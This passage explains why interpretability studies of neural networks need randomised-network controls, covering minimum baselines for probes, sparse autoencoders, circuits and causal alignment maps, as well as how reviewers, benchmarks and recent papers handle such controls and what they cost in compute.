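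Some hold that interpretability needs better methods rather than more statistics, but the two work best together. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improved methods are statistical remedies, such as limiting a probe's capacity or testing an SAE on held-out data. This is only partly convincing, because token entropy and alignment maps tested on new names separated trained from random networks by measuring something different. Calculating p-values for the original scores would not have separated them. But researchers needed random networks to show that the original scores were inadequate.

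Researchers who take the pragmatic view, judging explanations by their usefulness, also need to compare their results with a randomised control. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs did nearly as well as trained ones on some practical tests, so success on those tests could not show that the learned directions were responsible.

### Minimum controls for each kind of claim

For a **probe**, Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest one that works and reporting a control task, a comparison with probes trained on random representations, and results across several seeds and data splits. They also advise reporting the trend across layers, not just the best one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds the test against random networks with the same architecture. When the wording of the input could reveal the answer, the minimum should also include a text-only classifier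 like Garg's, because a trained network can beat a random one just by preserving the words better.

For an **SAE**, Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same analysis on a randomised transformer. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three partly frozen SAEs alongside the new one, with identical data and settings, and evaluating all four on every measure used to support the claim. In the frozen-decoder baseline, the decoder directions should have the same covariance as the activations, while the other two baselines start from uniformly random directions. Korznikov and colleagues also advise using several seeds where feasible and interpreting the gap between the new SAE and the baselines separately for each measure, rather than reporting a single pass or fail.

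Neither control replaces the other, because one randomises the transformer and the other randomises the SAE. Barez and colleagues advise testing SAEs by checking stability across seeds, running interventions and comparing them with other methods, but their advice does not include a random-transformer control.

Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a **circuit** with random sets of components of the same size. If a proposed circuit has 20 attention heads, the researcher switches off many random sets of 20 heads and checks whether this does less damage than switching off the circuit. They recommend the same comparison for the claim that the circuit is sufficient by itself. Shi and colleagues' tests with inflated circuits serve a similar purpose.

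These comparisons all use only the trained network, so they can't show whether the search method would also find circuits in a random network. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recommend running the method on null baselines, such as random models or shuffled weights, and checking that its results get worse. Conmy and colleagues' search on a reset network is an example. Researchers should replace deleted activations in the same way in both networks, because the replacement method affected how well the searches worked on the reset network.

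For a **causal alignment**, Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear map when there is reason to expect linear features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the IIA with a null and a measure of uncertainty. Researchers often report the IIA as a single number, even though it depends on a sample of input pairs and a partly random search for the map. The natural null is the IIA of the same kind of map, trained in the same way on a random network. Sutter and colleagues' results also suggest testing the map on names or objects absent from its training data, although they don't propose this as a standard.

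### What reviewers and recent papers do

Lan and colleagues write that interpretability has no widely enforced standards for auditing experiments, and they list missing tests against random models among its common pitfalls. They want the field to develop shared guidelines but warn against treating them as a checklist, since passing one can create a false sense of rigour. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues complained that many papers omit baselines, including random activations. Their general protocol includes random directions, individual neurons and principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), but not a random network.

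Formal review covers statistics more than null models. The 16-question checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which Korznikov and colleagues attach to their paper, has one question about error bars and significance tests and none about randomised controls. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated reviewer for interpretability research that also runs the code. Its five consistency checks include effect size and statistical significance. In one example, it failed a study that reported strong support for a circuit, although the circuit scored −4.2% of the baseline performance when tested. That is a serious error to catch, but none of the five checks involves running the method on a random network.

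Barez and colleagues describe four benchmarks: MIB for circuits and causal variables, AxBench for steering, RAVEL for locating features, and SAEBench for SAEs. They mention no requirement for a random-network baseline in any of them. A method can therefore rank well without its developers knowing what a randomised version would score, which is why Korznikov and colleagues added their baselines to tests from RAVEL and SAEBench.

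Some papers from 2026 report such controls voluntarily. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* uses random-weight models to measure how much training adds beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted regression. It also warns that readers can overinterpret a raw brain score reported without this comparison.

It is harder to establish how often studies of the largest models include a randomised control. *Position* (2026) audits ten interpretability papers, including the 2024 study that scaled SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, but it examines the assumptions behind causal claims, not the use of randomised controls. Bricken, Heap, Korznikov and their colleagues all ran their randomised controls for SAEs on models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

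Anyone can re-randomise a model whose final weights are public, but only the developer can do so for a closed model. Randomised controls can also take a lot of compute. Barez and colleagues report that training a set of cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that reconstruct the MLP outputs of every layer, took about 3,844 GPU-hours for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Training them on 20 random networks would take nearly 77,000 GPU-hours. A single random copy is more realistic. The smallest p-value it can give is 1/2, but it would still provide a rough estimate of the effect size.
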